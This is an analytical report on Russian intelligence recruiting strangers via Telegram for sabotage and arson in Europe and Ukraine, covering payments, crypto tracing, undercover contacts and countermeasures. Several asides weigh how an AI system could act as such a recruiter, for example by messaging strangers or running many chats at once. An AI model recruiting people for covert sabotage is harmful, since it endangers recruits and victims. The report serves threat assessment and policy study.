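An AI system has no cellmates, relatives or old comrades to recruit, so it would have to begin with strangers. The share of Russia's recruits who were strangers to their recruiters is therefore relevant. The CSIS and AP incident counts don't measure it. ICCT and GLOBSEC describe the recruitment routes but don't give the share of recruits who came through each. Leiden's summary of Schuurman's study mentions a prominent role for Telegram but gives no figure.

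Several sources say that most recruitment happened online, but none gives a figure for this. Vlasenko (2025), in *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe*, summarises the first ICCT–GLOBSEC report as finding that handlers recruited mainly online, particularly on Telegram, and also through friends and family. IISS divides the people involved into three groups, and by far the largest is unskilled people, often criminals or vulnerable individuals whom recruiters found online. Hans-Jakob Schindler, a terrorism expert, claims in the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025) that recruiters spot most agents in Russia-friendly Telegram channels and then contact them.

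ICDS (2025), from an Estonian security think tank, says that Telegram accounts for the vast majority of online recruitment. This claim covers only online recruitment, so it does not show how many recruits were recruited online.

The same body of research contains many examples of older ties:

- Friends played a crucial role in recruiting the youngest people. The first ICCT–GLOBSEC report found that kinship and friendship had an outsized influence more generally, according to Daly, and many of the women involved had partners who were already working for Russia.
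- Ukrainian refugees from occupied territory commonly heard from someone they had known before the war, who had stayed behind and now worked for the GRU.
- Some operations started in prison, where handlers made new contacts or used existing ones. One prisoner in Latvia coordinated an arson attack on a museum from his cell.
- Dieter S., whom a German court convicted over planned attacks on railways and military sites, had fought with a pro-Russian militia in eastern Ukraine a decade earlier and had stayed in touch with his commander.
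- Russian services recruit people at the border and inside Russia, an official of Estonia's security service said in a public statement that The Moscow Times quotes. People who need to travel to Russia are particularly exposed to this.

"Recruited online" can therefore describe recruitment by a stranger or by someone the recruit already knows, such as a GRU contact in Donbas who writes to a former neighbour on Telegram. An AI system could send the same message, but it would lack the shared past that made the message persuasive.

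How common online recruitment appears also depends on whether researchers count people or operations. Earl found his handlers in a Telegram channel, but Nii Mensah, Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena joined through people they knew. Counting operations would make the warehouse fire one case of online recruitment, while counting people would put most of the team under friends and acquaintances. Since roughly 90 percent of ICCT's recruits acted with at least one other person, the two methods could give very different results across the dataset.

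The share of operations is the more useful figure for assessing AI systems as recruiters. An AI system would need a stranger to accept the first approach, but that person could then recruit friends who would never have answered an anonymous message. Given the evidence, many teams plausibly formed this way, through online recruitment followed by recruitment through personal ties. Researchers could test this by recording, for each recruit, who made the first approach and whether the two already knew each other.

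### Network structure

Schuurman used social network analysis, which maps people as points and the known contacts between them as lines. The map shows who links otherwise separate groups and how many steps separate a recruit from an intelligence officer. He found that the networks were highly hierarchical and compartmentalised, with groups lower down knowing little about each other. Officers appear to work through handlers and intermediaries, which gives Russia grounds to deny responsibility.

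According to the abstract of *Russia's low-level agents*, Russian officers were inconsistent about their own security, which makes it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance. In some cases, investigators could connect a recruit directly to the intelligence services.

A map like this includes only contacts that somebody discovered. It may exaggerate compartmentalisation, because groups will look more isolated than they were if police never learn that their recruits spoke to each other. The direct links to officers are more reliable, because they are based on evidence that a contact took place.

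Intermediaries can form long chains. *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, an online repost of findings from the first ICCT–GLOBSEC report, quotes court records showing that one assignment passed through at least five people before it reached a heavily indebted 21-year-old who knew nothing of the wider context. Each extra person makes the sponsor harder to identify, but could also misunderstand the order, keep some of the money or talk to the police.

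A Lithuanian case from September 2024 shows that even a simple arson plot could involve considerable organisation. The GRU allegedly targeted a company that made military equipment for Ukraine. Two men, a Spanish citizen and a dual Spanish–Colombian citizen, made the first attempt. A Russian and a Belarusian then travelled from Spain for a second attempt, but failed to set the equipment alight. The network also had a Colombian intermediary in Spain and sent a Cuban to assess the damage. Sending an inspector suggests that the organisers did not entirely trust the recruits' reports, an example of the principal–agent problem.

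Some groups received training. Serbian police arrested 11 people in September 2025 over a series of provocations in France and Germany, including pigs' heads left outside mosques in the Paris area. A twelfth Serbian, still at large, had reportedly trained them for these missions in Serbia. Such recruits fall somewhere between intelligence officers and random strangers working from a phone.

### The Wagner recruiters

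The best-known recruiters are the former Wagner personnel described in the Financial Times investigation. Former employees of the "Troll Factory", the online propaganda operation run by Wagner's founder Yevgeny Prigozhin, reportedly helped too. The Moscow Times reported that European officials called the Wagner recruiters an "effective — if crude" tool for the GRU.

The Wagner recruiters' experience of signing up poor men for the war may explain why advertisements to strangers worked at all. However, the praise for these recruiters comes from unnamed officials. The published findings do not show how many recruits came through them, or whether those recruits did better than others.

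### The dispute over "disposable"

More than a third of the people in Schuurman's dataset took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. His preprint, *Russia's disposable agents* (2025), covered 127 people and used the popular phrase "disposable agents". The published article covers 145 people and calls them "low-level agents", and Leiden's summary says that they are not merely disposable.

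Many others still use the older term. Euronews reports that foreign operators usually discard low-level agents after a mission. A commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, *‘Disposable’ operatives for hire are a new menace for western countries* (2026), calls them "cannon fodder" and notes that their handler need not be in the same time zone.

The intelligence scholar Kevin Riehle (2026) wants to drop the word "disposable" altogether. He argues that analysts who concentrate on supposedly disposable agents overlook unidentified recruits who are moving on to more complex tasks. This is hard to test because those recruits are missing from the data, but the known cases lend it some support. ICCT describes recruits who began with simple jobs for very small sums and worked up to major arson or explosives attacks as their pay rose. A courier in the parcel plot also carried explosives hidden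 in food tins between Lithuania, Germany and Poland. Several of the Colombians whom ICCT links to the Lithuanian arson network had worked on other operations in Europe.

Schuurman's figure for reuse may still be too high. Someone who does three jobs gives the police three chances to identify him, so repeat recruits are more likely to enter a dataset. Suppose that 80 out of 100 recruits did one job and 20 did three, and that investigators had a one-in-five chance of identifying a recruit on each job. They would identify about 16 of the one-job recruits and ten of the repeat recruits, so repeat recruits would make up nearly 40 percent of the dataset instead of 20 percent.

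Arrests affect the figure in the opposite direction, because a recruit who goes to prison after his first fire might otherwise have set a second. Daniil Bardadim, for example, was already preparing another attack when police caught him. It isn't possible to say which effect is larger without knowing how many recruits remain unidentified.

Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "disposable" in two senses. Some mean that a handler uses a recruit once and then drops him. Schuurman's findings are good evidence against that as a general description, even if the true rate of reuse is only half of what he found. Others mean that the sponsor loses little when police arrest a recruit. *Russia’s “Disposable” Agents*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, defines disposables as hired, low-level operatives who are untrained and highly deniable, a definition that does not depend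 on how many jobs they do.

Russia can treat recruits as expendable and still reuse the good ones. But reuse makes them somewhat less expendable, because a man who has worked in three countries can tell the police about more people than a beginner can. He is also more valuable, because his handler already knows he follows instructions.

### Completed and foiled plots

*Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, the first ICCT–GLOBSEC report, covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. Recruits carried out 89 of them (81 percent), and the authorities foiled the other 21. This seems to contradict the Financial Times, which wrote that more plots had been thwarted than carried out.

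Secrecy could account for the whole difference. According to Vlasenko, the researchers said that the number of disrupted plots was probably "significantly higher", because intelligence services do not always disclose them. Police can stop a plot without telling anyone, but a burned building is hard to keep secret. If the security services had secretly foiled another 69 plots, foiled plots would outnumber the 89 completed ones. That number is not implausible, given the hundreds of suspected incidents in Germany alone.

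The newspaper and the ICCT–GLOBSEC list also described different things. The newspaper wrote about amateur saboteurs and the drawbacks of handing recruitment over to former Wagner members. The list includes people with closer ties to Russian intelligence, as well as acts of vandalism that almost anybody could manage. Both statements may well be true, but the newspaper published no count that others could check, so its claim is better treated as the view of well-placed sources.

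The 81 percent completion rate for Russia's recruits contrasts sharply with Dass's finding that 89 percent of ISIS's remotely directed plots failed. ISIS generally wanted its recruits to kill people, and often to die doing so, while many of Russia's recruits only had to damage property and leave. Prosecutors also tend to bring foiled terrorist plots to public trial, so Dass's data probably omit fewer failures. Because of these differences, the two rates don't show that Russian handlers were several times more capable.

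"Success" in these figures means only that the recruits carried out the act. Russia may gain even when they do not, because European services spend time and money stopping them. A senior European intelligence official told the Associated Press that this was a round-the-clock effort involving all the services. But many completed acts achieved very little. IISS concluded that the campaign had failed in its main purpose, since European countries had kept up military aid to Ukraine and increased their defence spending. It also warned that an attack with mass casualties was possible and that arrests were unlikely to deter the Russian services, according to The Kyiv Independent.

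The strict inclusion rule also leaves out some successful operations. If a recruit sets a fire and the police take it for an accident or insurance fraud, it will not appear in the ICCT–GLOBSEC dataset, and neither will obvious sabotage that nobody can trace to a sponsor. The datasets therefore can't show how often a sponsor stays hidden, because they list only operations that somebody has already connected to Russia.

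## Payment traces, undercover contacts with recruiters, and public countermeasures

Court files and incident datasets usually begin with a fire or an arrest. Evidence about the transaction between handler and recruit also comes from specialists who have traced some of the money handlers sent, and from journalists and researchers who have posed as recruits to find out what handlers offer. Neither source can show how many strangers agree to take part, but together they help explain what recruits expect to gain and whether they get it.

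### How researchers got the evidence

The main public account of the payments is RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*. It draws on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw for law enforcement officials, academics, investigative journalists and policy experts, and on interviews with firms that trace cryptocurrency. These firms can follow payments because Bitcoin and similar currencies record transfers on a public ledger, the blockchain. The ledger shows which accounts, or wallets, sent and received the money, but not who owns them.

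The workshop participants are unnamed, and RUSI describes only two traced cases in any detail. Analysts also have no list of all sabotage payments from which to pick a representative sample. They trace the payments they learn about, typically after an arrest.

The best-documented undercover contact is in *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by the journalism network OCCRP and four partner outlets. The reporters invented Valeri Ivanov, a Russian-speaking land surveyor in Estonia who wanted extra income, and gave him a social media profile and a fake identity document. In July 2024, a reporter posing as Ivanov wrote to a Telegram account that pro-Russian channels had advertised.

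Automated menus asked Ivanov for his language and country, but a person seemed to write the other messages. The recruiter wanted proof of identity and details of Ivanov's military experience, and was disappointed that he worked alone. In one short conversation, the recruiter offered Ivanov money for arson and murder. When Ivanov asked for the address of a target, the recruiter told him to suggest his own.

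OCCRP showed the transcript to five security agencies in four countries, and four of the agencies said it closely resembled cases they had seen. At the time, nobody had publicly linked the account to a particular attack. The account now appears to be one of the two that Dylan Earl messaged before the London warehouse fire, because the advertisements match. If so, it was still recruiting three months after police arrested him.

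Some of RUSI's workshop participants had also posed as recruits on Telegram. Recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or basic personal details, did not verify this information, and gave them a list of tasks to choose from.

These exchanges show how a handler treats someone who has answered an advertisement, but not how many real people answer. The reporters ended the conversation before doing any job, so they never learned whether the recruiter would have paid. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security think tank, told OCCRP that this sort of recruitment was "trash fishing", with a low success rate but minimal costs. He gave no figure for the success rate.

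### Motive and price

A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money is the main motive in about 95 percent of recruitment cases in Poland, according to RUSI. RUSI does not explain how the officer arrived at this figure, but other evidence is consistent with it. ICCT found few recruits who clearly supported the Kremlin. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service told OCCRP that most collaborators there had criminal backgrounds or lived in deprived circumstances, and that money motivated them.

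Even so, the recruits may not have been politically indifferent. Ivanov's recruiter did not discuss politics with him but had advertised on pro-Russian channels, whose readers were more likely than most people to be comfortable with the work. Money may have been the deciding factor only among people who had no strong objection to helping Russia.

According to RUSI, handlers have offered recruits a few dollars to spray graffiti, $400 to put up a hidden camera and up to $10,000 for crimes as serious as murder. Workshop participants described payments of a few hundred to a few thousand euros. One said handlers often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe receive, although the organisers of the Vilnius IKEA fire promised their Ukrainian recruit much more.

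The recruiter in OCCRP's investigation offered $10,000 for burning a tank or an armoured vehicle and the same for killing someone. He said that burning a civilian car was not even a mission. These prices look more like bait than serious offers, because a murder paid no more than burning a vehicle. RUSI's top figure is also $10,000, but it may come from the same investigation, so it may not be independent confirmation.

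### Why handlers can refuse to pay

Several of RUSI's participants said that recruits often do not receive the promised money. The IKEA arsonist got a used car but not his €10,000, and the payment for the fires linked to Keir Starmer never came. It is unclear how common this is, because most known examples come from criminal cases, where a defendant may have good reason to deny receiving money.

Handlers can withhold payment partly because it isn't due until the job is done. Ivanov's recruiter told him that he would get his money only afterward. This protects the handler from recruits who take the money and disappear, but it leaves recruits with no way to force the handler to pay. A recruit can't sue for payment for arson, usually doesn't know who owes him the money, and would have to confess if he went to the police.

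Whether the handler then pays depends on what the recruit is still worth to him. Suppose he has promised €3,000. If he keeps the money, he loses any further work from this recruit and may put off other people who hear about it. If he never intended to use the recruit again and nobody else finds out, he loses nothing by refusing to pay. But if he expects the recruit's next job to be worth more than €3,000 to him, he is better off paying.

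This reasoning suggests that handlers cheat some recruits and pay others. That would fit the repeat recruits whom Schuurman and ICCT found, since few would have come back if handlers hadn't paid them the first time.

In the longer run, non-payment should make recruitment harder. People who expect to be cheated will refuse or ask for money in advance. A handler who pays in advance risks losing the money to someone who has no intention of doing the job. An AI system hiring strangers would face the same distrust, even if it was going to pay, because recruits could not tell it apart from handlers who cheat.

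However, word may spread slowly. Many cheated recruits are in custody, and those still free can hardly complain in public. Handlers can also recruit people in other countries who have not followed the trials. No one seems to have measured whether recruits have become scarcer or more likely to demand payment in advance, so the long-run effect is still a prediction.

### Laken Pavan's bitcoin

A small payment can leave a lot of evidence, as in the case of Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian army reservist. *The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper et al., 2025) draws on more than 1,400 pages of Polish court documents, including over 300 messages between Pavan and his handler.

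Pavan was recruited in person, not online. He had defended Russia's war in Telegram groups, and in April 2024 he flew to Moscow and went on to occupied Donetsk, where he tried to join the Russian army. Men who said they were from the FSB detained and questioned him there. He told Polish prosecutors that they had promised him citizenship and an apartment if he worked for Russia and threatened to kill him if he refused. He was to travel around Europe taking photographs and later enlist in the Ukrainian army, although he did not speak Ukrainian. He met his handler, whom he knew only as "Slon", in Donetsk and worked remotely after that.

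Pavan ran short of money in Copenhagen and pestered Slon for days before receiving just over $500 in bitcoin on 20 and 21 May. He then flew to Warsaw, which was cheaper and where he could more easily change the bitcoin into cash. Within about two days of arriving, he was drunk and frightened and asked a hotel receptionist to call the police. The court documents contain no sign that he had passed on any sensitive information.

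A Canadian teenager jailed in Poland as a spy for Russia pleaded guilty and received a 20-month sentence, well below the usual five-year minimum, because of his age and cooperation. In July 2025 a Polish court said he could leave prison early under certain conditions, according to Reuters' *Canadian teen jailed in Poland as Russia spy may be freed early* (2025).

At the request of Saito and colleagues, two tracing firms followed the payments back through several wallets to one that had processed about $600 million since June 2022. The journalists could not find out who owned it. One firm noticed that the connected wallets sent money during Moscow business hours, but this is only suggestive, since several other countries share Moscow's time zone. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's cybercrime bureau, told the journalists that such patterns were not enough to identify Russia's services, and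 compared them to a knife without fingerprints found at a crime scene.

The evidence that Pavan worked for the FSB is therefore mainly his own testimony and the messages. The payments support his account but could not have identified the sponsor on their own. He told police that he had also been given $2,000 in cash before leaving Donetsk, so the payments were only about a fifth of what he received.

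Analysts disagree about how hard the handlers tried to hide the payments. RUSI calls payments in such cases generally unsophisticated and concludes that Russia puts speed and ease above its agents' security. Global Ledger, one of the two firms, saw a pattern typical of money laundering. Outsiders could still trace the payments a year later, but they knew where to start only because Pavan had turned himself in.

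### Three recruits and one wallet

The second traced case in RUSI's paper is more promising for prevention. According to a workshop participant from the tracing industry, three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, from the same wallet. The wallet probably belonged to a broker who exchanged cash for cryptocurrency. The participant attributed the operation to the GRU.

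If handlers keep using the same wallet, one arrest could lead investigators to other recruits. RUSI suggests that police could even use such patterns to identify saboteurs in real time if they get the information early enough.

This is plausible but unproven. The participant and the three recruits are unnamed, so outsiders cannot check the account, and companies that sell tracing have a commercial interest in its success. A broker may also have many innocent customers, so a payment from his wallet would justify a closer look at someone already under suspicion but would be weak grounds on its own for treating a stranger as a saboteur. If a handler pays after the job, there is no payment to trace until the damage is done, so tracing would help mainly with a recruit's next job or with other people paid from the same source.

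### Germany's warning to recruits

On 2 September 2025, Germany's federal criminal police office (BKA) and three intelligence services launched a campaign called "Don't become a disposable agent!" It aimed to get social media users to ignore recruitment attempts and report them instead (BKA, 2025). The BKA warned that handlers "use" recruits and then "throw them away", according to the Arab News article *German authorities warn people against becoming ‘disposable agents’ for Russia*.

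That message fits the evidence on motive. Someone prepared to risk prison for money may be more swayed by learning that the money often doesn't come. Some of RUSI's participants recommended the same approach, and RUSI also says campaigns should focus on recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers.

In its answer to questions from the AfD party, published in Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026), the German government says the campaign achieved its goal because it attracted public attention. But attention was only a means to the campaign's stated aim, and the government gave no figures on how many people reported an approach or turned one down.

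Readers could not work this out from the rest of the answer either. The government would not disclose the number of known recruitment attempts, for security reasons. It also said that federal prosecutors do not record whether a suspect is a disposable agent, so counting the cases would mean searching a vast number of files by hand. The latest rise in sabotage that IISS recorded is little help in assessing this one national campaign because, although it covers almost exactly the campaign's first year, it is for the whole continent.

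The campaign's reach is probably limited too, because many recruits live abroad. A Moldovan or Serbian who travels to Germany for one job is unlikely to have seen a German public information campaign before accepting the job.

Germany has also raised the penalty for working for a foreign intelligence service. Since 2 April 2026 the standard sentence has been six months to ten years in prison; previously it was a fine or up to five years. It is too early to tell whether this deters anyone, and longer sentences can only deter recruits who have heard of them and realise whom they are working for. The government argues that an average user can often suspect from the kind of task on offer that an intelligence service is behind it.

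In *Putin's secret terror in Germany*, Urbancik reports a more aggressive idea from the disinformation expert Christopher Nehring, which is to fill pro-Russian channels with AI-generated fake profiles that pose as potential recruits and waste handlers' time. Ivanov's fake papers passed easily, which suggests that this could work, although it is unclear whether German law would allow it. It would be less effective against an AI recruiter, which could hold hundreds of conversations at once and would lose little by talking to decoys.

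### Identity checks at exchanges

RUSI regards the point where cryptocurrency becomes cash as the weakest part of the payment chain. Financial rules already require many exchanges to identify their customers, but enforcement is uneven. RUSI wants authorities to focus on small exchanges and cash desks and require these businesses to keep wallet records that investigators can audit. Its participants expected stricter enforcement to constrain handlers and recruits significantly, but RUSI offers no before-and-after comparison.

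Such checks would probably help investigations more than prevention. Pavan could have shown his own passport when he exchanged his bitcoin, and $500 would not have looked unusual for a teenage traveller. But a check attaches a name to a payment, which could help police find others the handler has paid. RUSI also describes payments in cash and goods, so rules for exchanges can cover only some payments.

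### Telegram and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These "very large online platforms" must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to public security, as National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains. Telegram has reported 41 million users, but experts cited by RUSI put the figure closer to 75 million.

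In August 2026, Austria asked for Telegram to come under the stricter EU rules, and the European Commission was still examining Telegram's user numbers, according to Anadolu's *Austria seeks stricter EU oversight of Telegram* (2026). As of 6 November 2026, Telegram was not on the Commission's list of designated platforms.

Below the threshold, Telegram's duties mostly concern illegal content. According to *What a Growing Telegram Disinformation Network Reveals About the DSA* (Karadzic and Alvarado Rincón, 2026), it must let users report such content and act on the reports. The Belgian regulator is responsible for supervising the company, according to a Commission answer published by the European Parliament.

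The case of Ivanov's recruiter is a test of these lighter rules. A large public Telegram channel had repeatedly advertised the recruiter's account for about a year. On the day journalists asked Telegram about the channel, founder Pavel Durov announced a new crackdown, and the company partly blocked that channel and several smaller ones in multiple EU countries. A Telegram representative told OCCRP that no EU authority had ever reported the channels through the official route, and that the company normally removes properly reported content within an hour.

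Telegram has an obvious interest in blaming the authorities, but if the claim is true, nobody had used an existing power. Stricter rules would still help because they would require Telegram to look for the risk itself instead of waiting for reports.

The effect of removing channels may not last. In a study of intimate images shared without consent, AI Forensics found that several Telegram groups reappeared under new names within hours of being closed, according to Punto Informatico's *Immagini non consensuali in gruppi Telegram italiani*. A recruiter who spent years building a channel's audience might find it harder to recover than people who trade images in private groups, but he needs only a few replies.

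Designation as a very large online platform under EU law might not cover recruiters' private chats. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because its public Channels feature had reached 45 million users, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). The new duties do not apply to private messages, according to MLex's *WhatsApp designated as very large online platform under EU digital service law* (2026). A similar decision on Telegram would cover the channels that advertised the recruiter's account, but not the chat in which he offered Ivanov work.

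Enforcement can also take years. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025.

### Faster inquiries across borders

RUSI describes a "speed gap" in which money moves faster than investigators can get permission, data and help from abroad. It recommends quicker procedures for freezing wallets and obtaining records from exchanges, and bringing financial specialists into sabotage investigations from the start. Another RUSI publication, *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia’s ‘Disposable Agents’*, argues that European institutions too often treat a warehouse fire as arson and surveillance as a separate crime, when both may belong to one campaign. It recommends that investigators look for shared recruitment channels, payments and handlers.

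Polish and Lithuanian authorities jointly investigated the attacks that included the IKEA fire, and their work led to convictions. Lithuania, Poland and several other countries investigated the courier parcels through a team supported by Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, and that case led to a trial. Both investigations, however, began after the attacks.

Even a much faster system would struggle to stop some first attacks. In London, Earl relayed the warehouse job and his recruits set the fire on the same day. Pavan was in custody within about two days of his last bitcoin payment, but only because he turned himself in. A faster system is more likely to help stop a second or third job for the same handler. RUSI does not cite a case in which a frozen wallet or a quicker request for records prevented an attack.

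## Official claims from Ukraine, Russia and Israel

Nearly all the European cases point to Russia, so they don't show whether the method would work for other sponsors. Security services in Ukraine, Russia and Israel each say that an enemy state hires people in their country through Telegram, and some of their totals are far larger than any European dataset. But these services are parties to the conflicts they describe, so they want to discredit the enemy, deter potential recruits and show that they are catching people. They also choose which cases to announce.

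A verdict gives some protection against these biases, though less than a verdict in London would. Ukraine and Russia are trying alleged saboteurs during a war, and the public often learns about a verdict from the service that made the arrest.

### Ukraine's totals

In May 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) said that it and the police had detained more than 600 people over terrorist attacks, sabotage and arson in about a year, according to UNN's *Sabotage and terrorist attacks* (2025). About a quarter were minors. The SBU's newest claim, reported in Fakty ICTV's *Підпали, вибухівка і диверсії* (2026), is that Russian services recruited 365 minors between 2024 and 2026, or 26.4 percent of all recruits. That implies about 1,380 recruits in total, eight times as many as ICCT and GLOBSEC identified across Europe in four years.

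The first SBU total is for people detained and the second is for people "recruited", and the SBU has not published a list that outsiders could check. If the two totals measure the same thing, the pace has changed little, from about 50 people a month in the first year to slightly over 40 a month since.

Prosecutors count about one-eighth as many minors as the SBU claims. Since the start of the full-scale invasion, they have charged 45 minors whom they say Russia recruited. Courts have convicted 23, and the other 22 are still on trial.

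Some of the missing minors were probably too young to charge, since criminal responsibility for sabotage begins at 14 and the SBU says it has caught 13-year-olds. Others may face ordinary charges that do not mention Russia. For example, when the SBU announced in November 2026 that it had caught five "Russian agents" in four cities, all five became suspects in property damage by arson, according to UA.News' *The SBU detained five Russian agents who were responsible for arson attacks*.

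Recruits in Ukraine also seem to differ from those elsewhere in Europe. In Ukrainska Pravda's *СБУ* (2025), an SBU spokesman says 55 percent were unemployed and only 7 percent had previous convictions. Minors made up roughly a quarter of recruits in Ukraine, compared with about 6 percent of the ICCT–GLOBSEC dataset. Russia can send a Moldovan or a Serbian to Paris for a few days, but getting outsiders into a country at war is harder, which may be why handlers rely more on local teenagers in Ukraine.

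Babel's *З весни 2024 року в Україні затримали понад 700 людей* (2025) reports that about 50 minors in Ukraine had told the police about an approach by the end of May 2025, and that the SBU had detained about 175 by the middle of that year. These figures come closer than most to showing how many people refuse, but comparing them would probably overstate the share of teenagers who agree, because someone who ignores a message from a stranger rarely tells the police about it.

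### What Ukrainian courts have tested

In 2026 a court sentenced an unemployed man from the Odesa region to ten years in prison for burning a soldier's car and attacking a village community club. Interfax-Ukraine reports that a Russian contact found him in a Telegram chat where he was looking for easy money. A pro-Russian channel later published his video of the club as proof of an "underground" in the region. The man did not plead guilty, so prosecutors had to prove their case, but the published account comes from them and the SBU.

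Another court sentenced two 27-year-old foreigners to 12 years in prison each. According to Censor.NET's *Arson attacks ordered by Russia*, a handler recruited one of them on Telegram, where he had been posting comments supporting the invasion. The recruit then brought in the other man, an acquaintance. They set fire to an administrative building the day after they reached Chernivtsi. Agents arrested them in November 2025 as they prepared another attack. Like Dylan Earl's team, the pair formed through one online contact and one personal tie, but the man recruited online already sympathised with Russia.

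Independent court reporting gives a better idea of how such cases work from the inside. JusticeInfo's *Ukraine* follows a group of teenagers in Kropyvnytskyi. Investigators say a 17-year-old found an FSB channel in August 2024 and recruited three friends, one of them 15. The group burned military vehicles, damaged a power substation and set fire to a flight academy's helicopter, though rain put out the helicopter fire. Handlers paid between 700 and 1,600 euros per attack, most of it to the 17-year-old. These payments fit the idea that handlers pay recruits they hope to use again.

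By mid-2025 only the lookout had been sentenced. He pleaded guilty to attempted damage to a power facility and received two years' probation. His friends had offered him about 200 euros, and he allegedly did not know they were working for the FSB.

The charges can make an attack sound more serious than it was. A court in Chernihiv convicted a 17-year-old of treason and gave him a suspended sentence for setting a fire that only blackened a railway signalling cabinet. In Nizhyn, four teenagers face sabotage charges over similar fires. A lawyer for three of them told JusticeInfo for *The young agents of Russia* that his clients admit burning the cabinets but meant only to earn money, and that courts in dozens of comparable cases had convicted people of damaging transport and property rather than sabotage. A count of "saboteurs" therefore depends on how courts judge the purpose of such fires.

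### Recruits killed by the bombs they carried

Four explosions in less than six weeks in early 2025 killed people who were carrying bombs for handlers. On 1 February a device killed a 21-year-old unemployed man as he entered a military enlistment office in Rivne and injured eight service members. Zadorozhnyy's *Russian intelligence behind deadly Rivne draft office bombing, Ukraine's SBU claims* reports the SBU's claim that Russian operatives recruited him on Telegram, then set off the device remotely to get rid of an unnecessary witness. Four days later another carrier died near an enlistment office in Kamianets-Podilskyi. The town's mayor said Russia had detonated the bomb remotely, according to Euromaidan Press' *The cost of "easy money"* (2025).

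In the third case, in Mykolaiv on 14 February, a bomb killed three soldiers and the woman who brought it, according to *Кожен п'ятий завербований спецслужбами РФ в Україні — неповнолітній* (Мельничук, 2025). New Lines Magazine reports that her contact had told her she was delivering a large sum of money. Four teenagers aged 14 to 17 had built the bomb on instructions from handlers and passed it on.

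If that account is right, Mykolaiv is the strongest example so far of a handler dividing a difficult attack among people without training. The ISIS cell in Hyderabad failed to make a working explosive from a video, and the courier parcels of 2024 appear to have needed specialists. In Mykolaiv the builders were children, and the carrier agreed only to run an errand. However, no court had tried the arrested teenagers when these details came out.

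The explosion in Ivano-Frankivsk on 11 March killed a 17-year-old, and his 15-year-old friend lost both legs. The SBU accused Russia of blowing up "two of their own agents", according to Arab News, but *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage* says that the device went off prematurely. An accident seems at least as likely, because the boys were still carrying the bomb to where they were supposed to plant it, and a handler who set it off on purpose would have prevented the planned attack.

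The motive in Rivne is ambiguous for a different reason. Killing the recruit removed a witness and avoided paying him, but a handler who only wanted the bomb to go off inside the building would have acted the same way. The deaths are well documented in all four cases, but the claim that handlers meant to kill their recruits comes mostly from the SBU, which uses it to warn others against taking such work.

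A sponsor who deceives the carrier can mount what is in effect a suicide attack without finding anyone willing to die, but the plan can fail if the carrier checks what they are carrying. The International Bar Association's *Russia's exploitation of children in the war in Ukraine* describes a 19-year-old who thought he had been hired to spray paint on a police station. He looked in the bag, found a bomb and went to the police. Officers arrested him anyway, which might discourage others from coming forward.

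Handlers have also used threats. In October 2026 the SBU said that Russian operatives had posed as SBU officers and threatened two teenagers with prosecution for treason unless they helped an "investigation". The handlers recruited them separately for the same plan. One set several trucks on fire and the other was supposed to block a road, according to UA.News' *Russia recruited teenagers to carry out sabotage operations in the Kyiv region*. No court has tested this account, including the claim of coercion.

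Deaths among the intended victims are much less common than burned cars. Farrell wrote in February 2026 that successful killings of soldiers remained "a rarity" (*Vehicle explosion kills soldier in Odesa, authorities suspect terrorist attack*). The SBU has since reported several assassination plots. In one, a man recruited through Telegram allegedly scouted military sites in Kharkiv, then began preparing a bomb for a special forces commander. Agents stopped him metres from the planned site, according to the Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains Russia's GRU agent*.

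### Russia's accusations against Ukraine

Russia accuses Ukraine of using almost the same method. On 9 October 2026 the FSB said that courts had sentenced 39 people from 17 regions, aged 15 to 30, to between 10 and 26 years in prison. They had allegedly burned aircraft, transport and communications equipment, or planned railway sabotage, for Ukrainian intelligence services that recruited them through Telegram groups. Kommersant's *ФСБ* (2026) reports the FSB's claim that handlers afterwards blocked the recruits or paid them much less than promised. The FSB has the same reason as Germany's police to publicise this claim, whether or not it is true in every case.

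All 39 have been convicted. However, Russian courts hear terrorism and sabotage cases behind closed doors, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Over 150 minors convicted of terrorism and sabotage in Russia* (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot see what evidence linked the defendants to Ukraine or whether the defence challenged it, which weakens the verdicts as evidence.

Neither Kommersant nor Interfax's *Суды назначили от 10 до 26 лет колонии 39 россиянам за поджоги* includes a Ukrainian reply to the FSB's statement. Africanews' *Russia* (2026) notes that Ukrainian authorities rarely claim responsibility for attacks inside Russia. Silence from them neither confirms nor refutes the FSB's statement.

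The independent Russian outlet Mediazona provides a partial check on the official claims. By June 2026 it had counted at least 240 minors whom Russian authorities had detained since the invasion over alleged attacks on infrastructure, most often for burning railway signalling cabinets. The youngest was 11. According to law enforcement, at least 205 had agreed to carry out the attacks for money. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026) reports Mediazona's finding that the teenagers typically did not know of any connection to the war, because recruiters presented the fires as insurance fraud or a quarrel between businesses.

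Mediazona also notes that some footage of the fires appeared on the social media accounts of Ukrainian military intelligence. This is the best public evidence of Ukrainian involvement, because recruits usually send such videos to their handlers. The footage covers only some of the fires, though, and an intelligence service could repost a video it found elsewhere.

The human rights group Memorial says that Russian authorities often bring terrorism charges without enough evidence, and that war-related cases increasingly involve entrapment by the FSB. Entrapment matters more in these cases than in the American ISIS cases, where the planner abroad was real. If an FSB officer posed as the Ukrainian handler, the case shows that a young Russian was willing to take the job, but not that Ukraine offered it.

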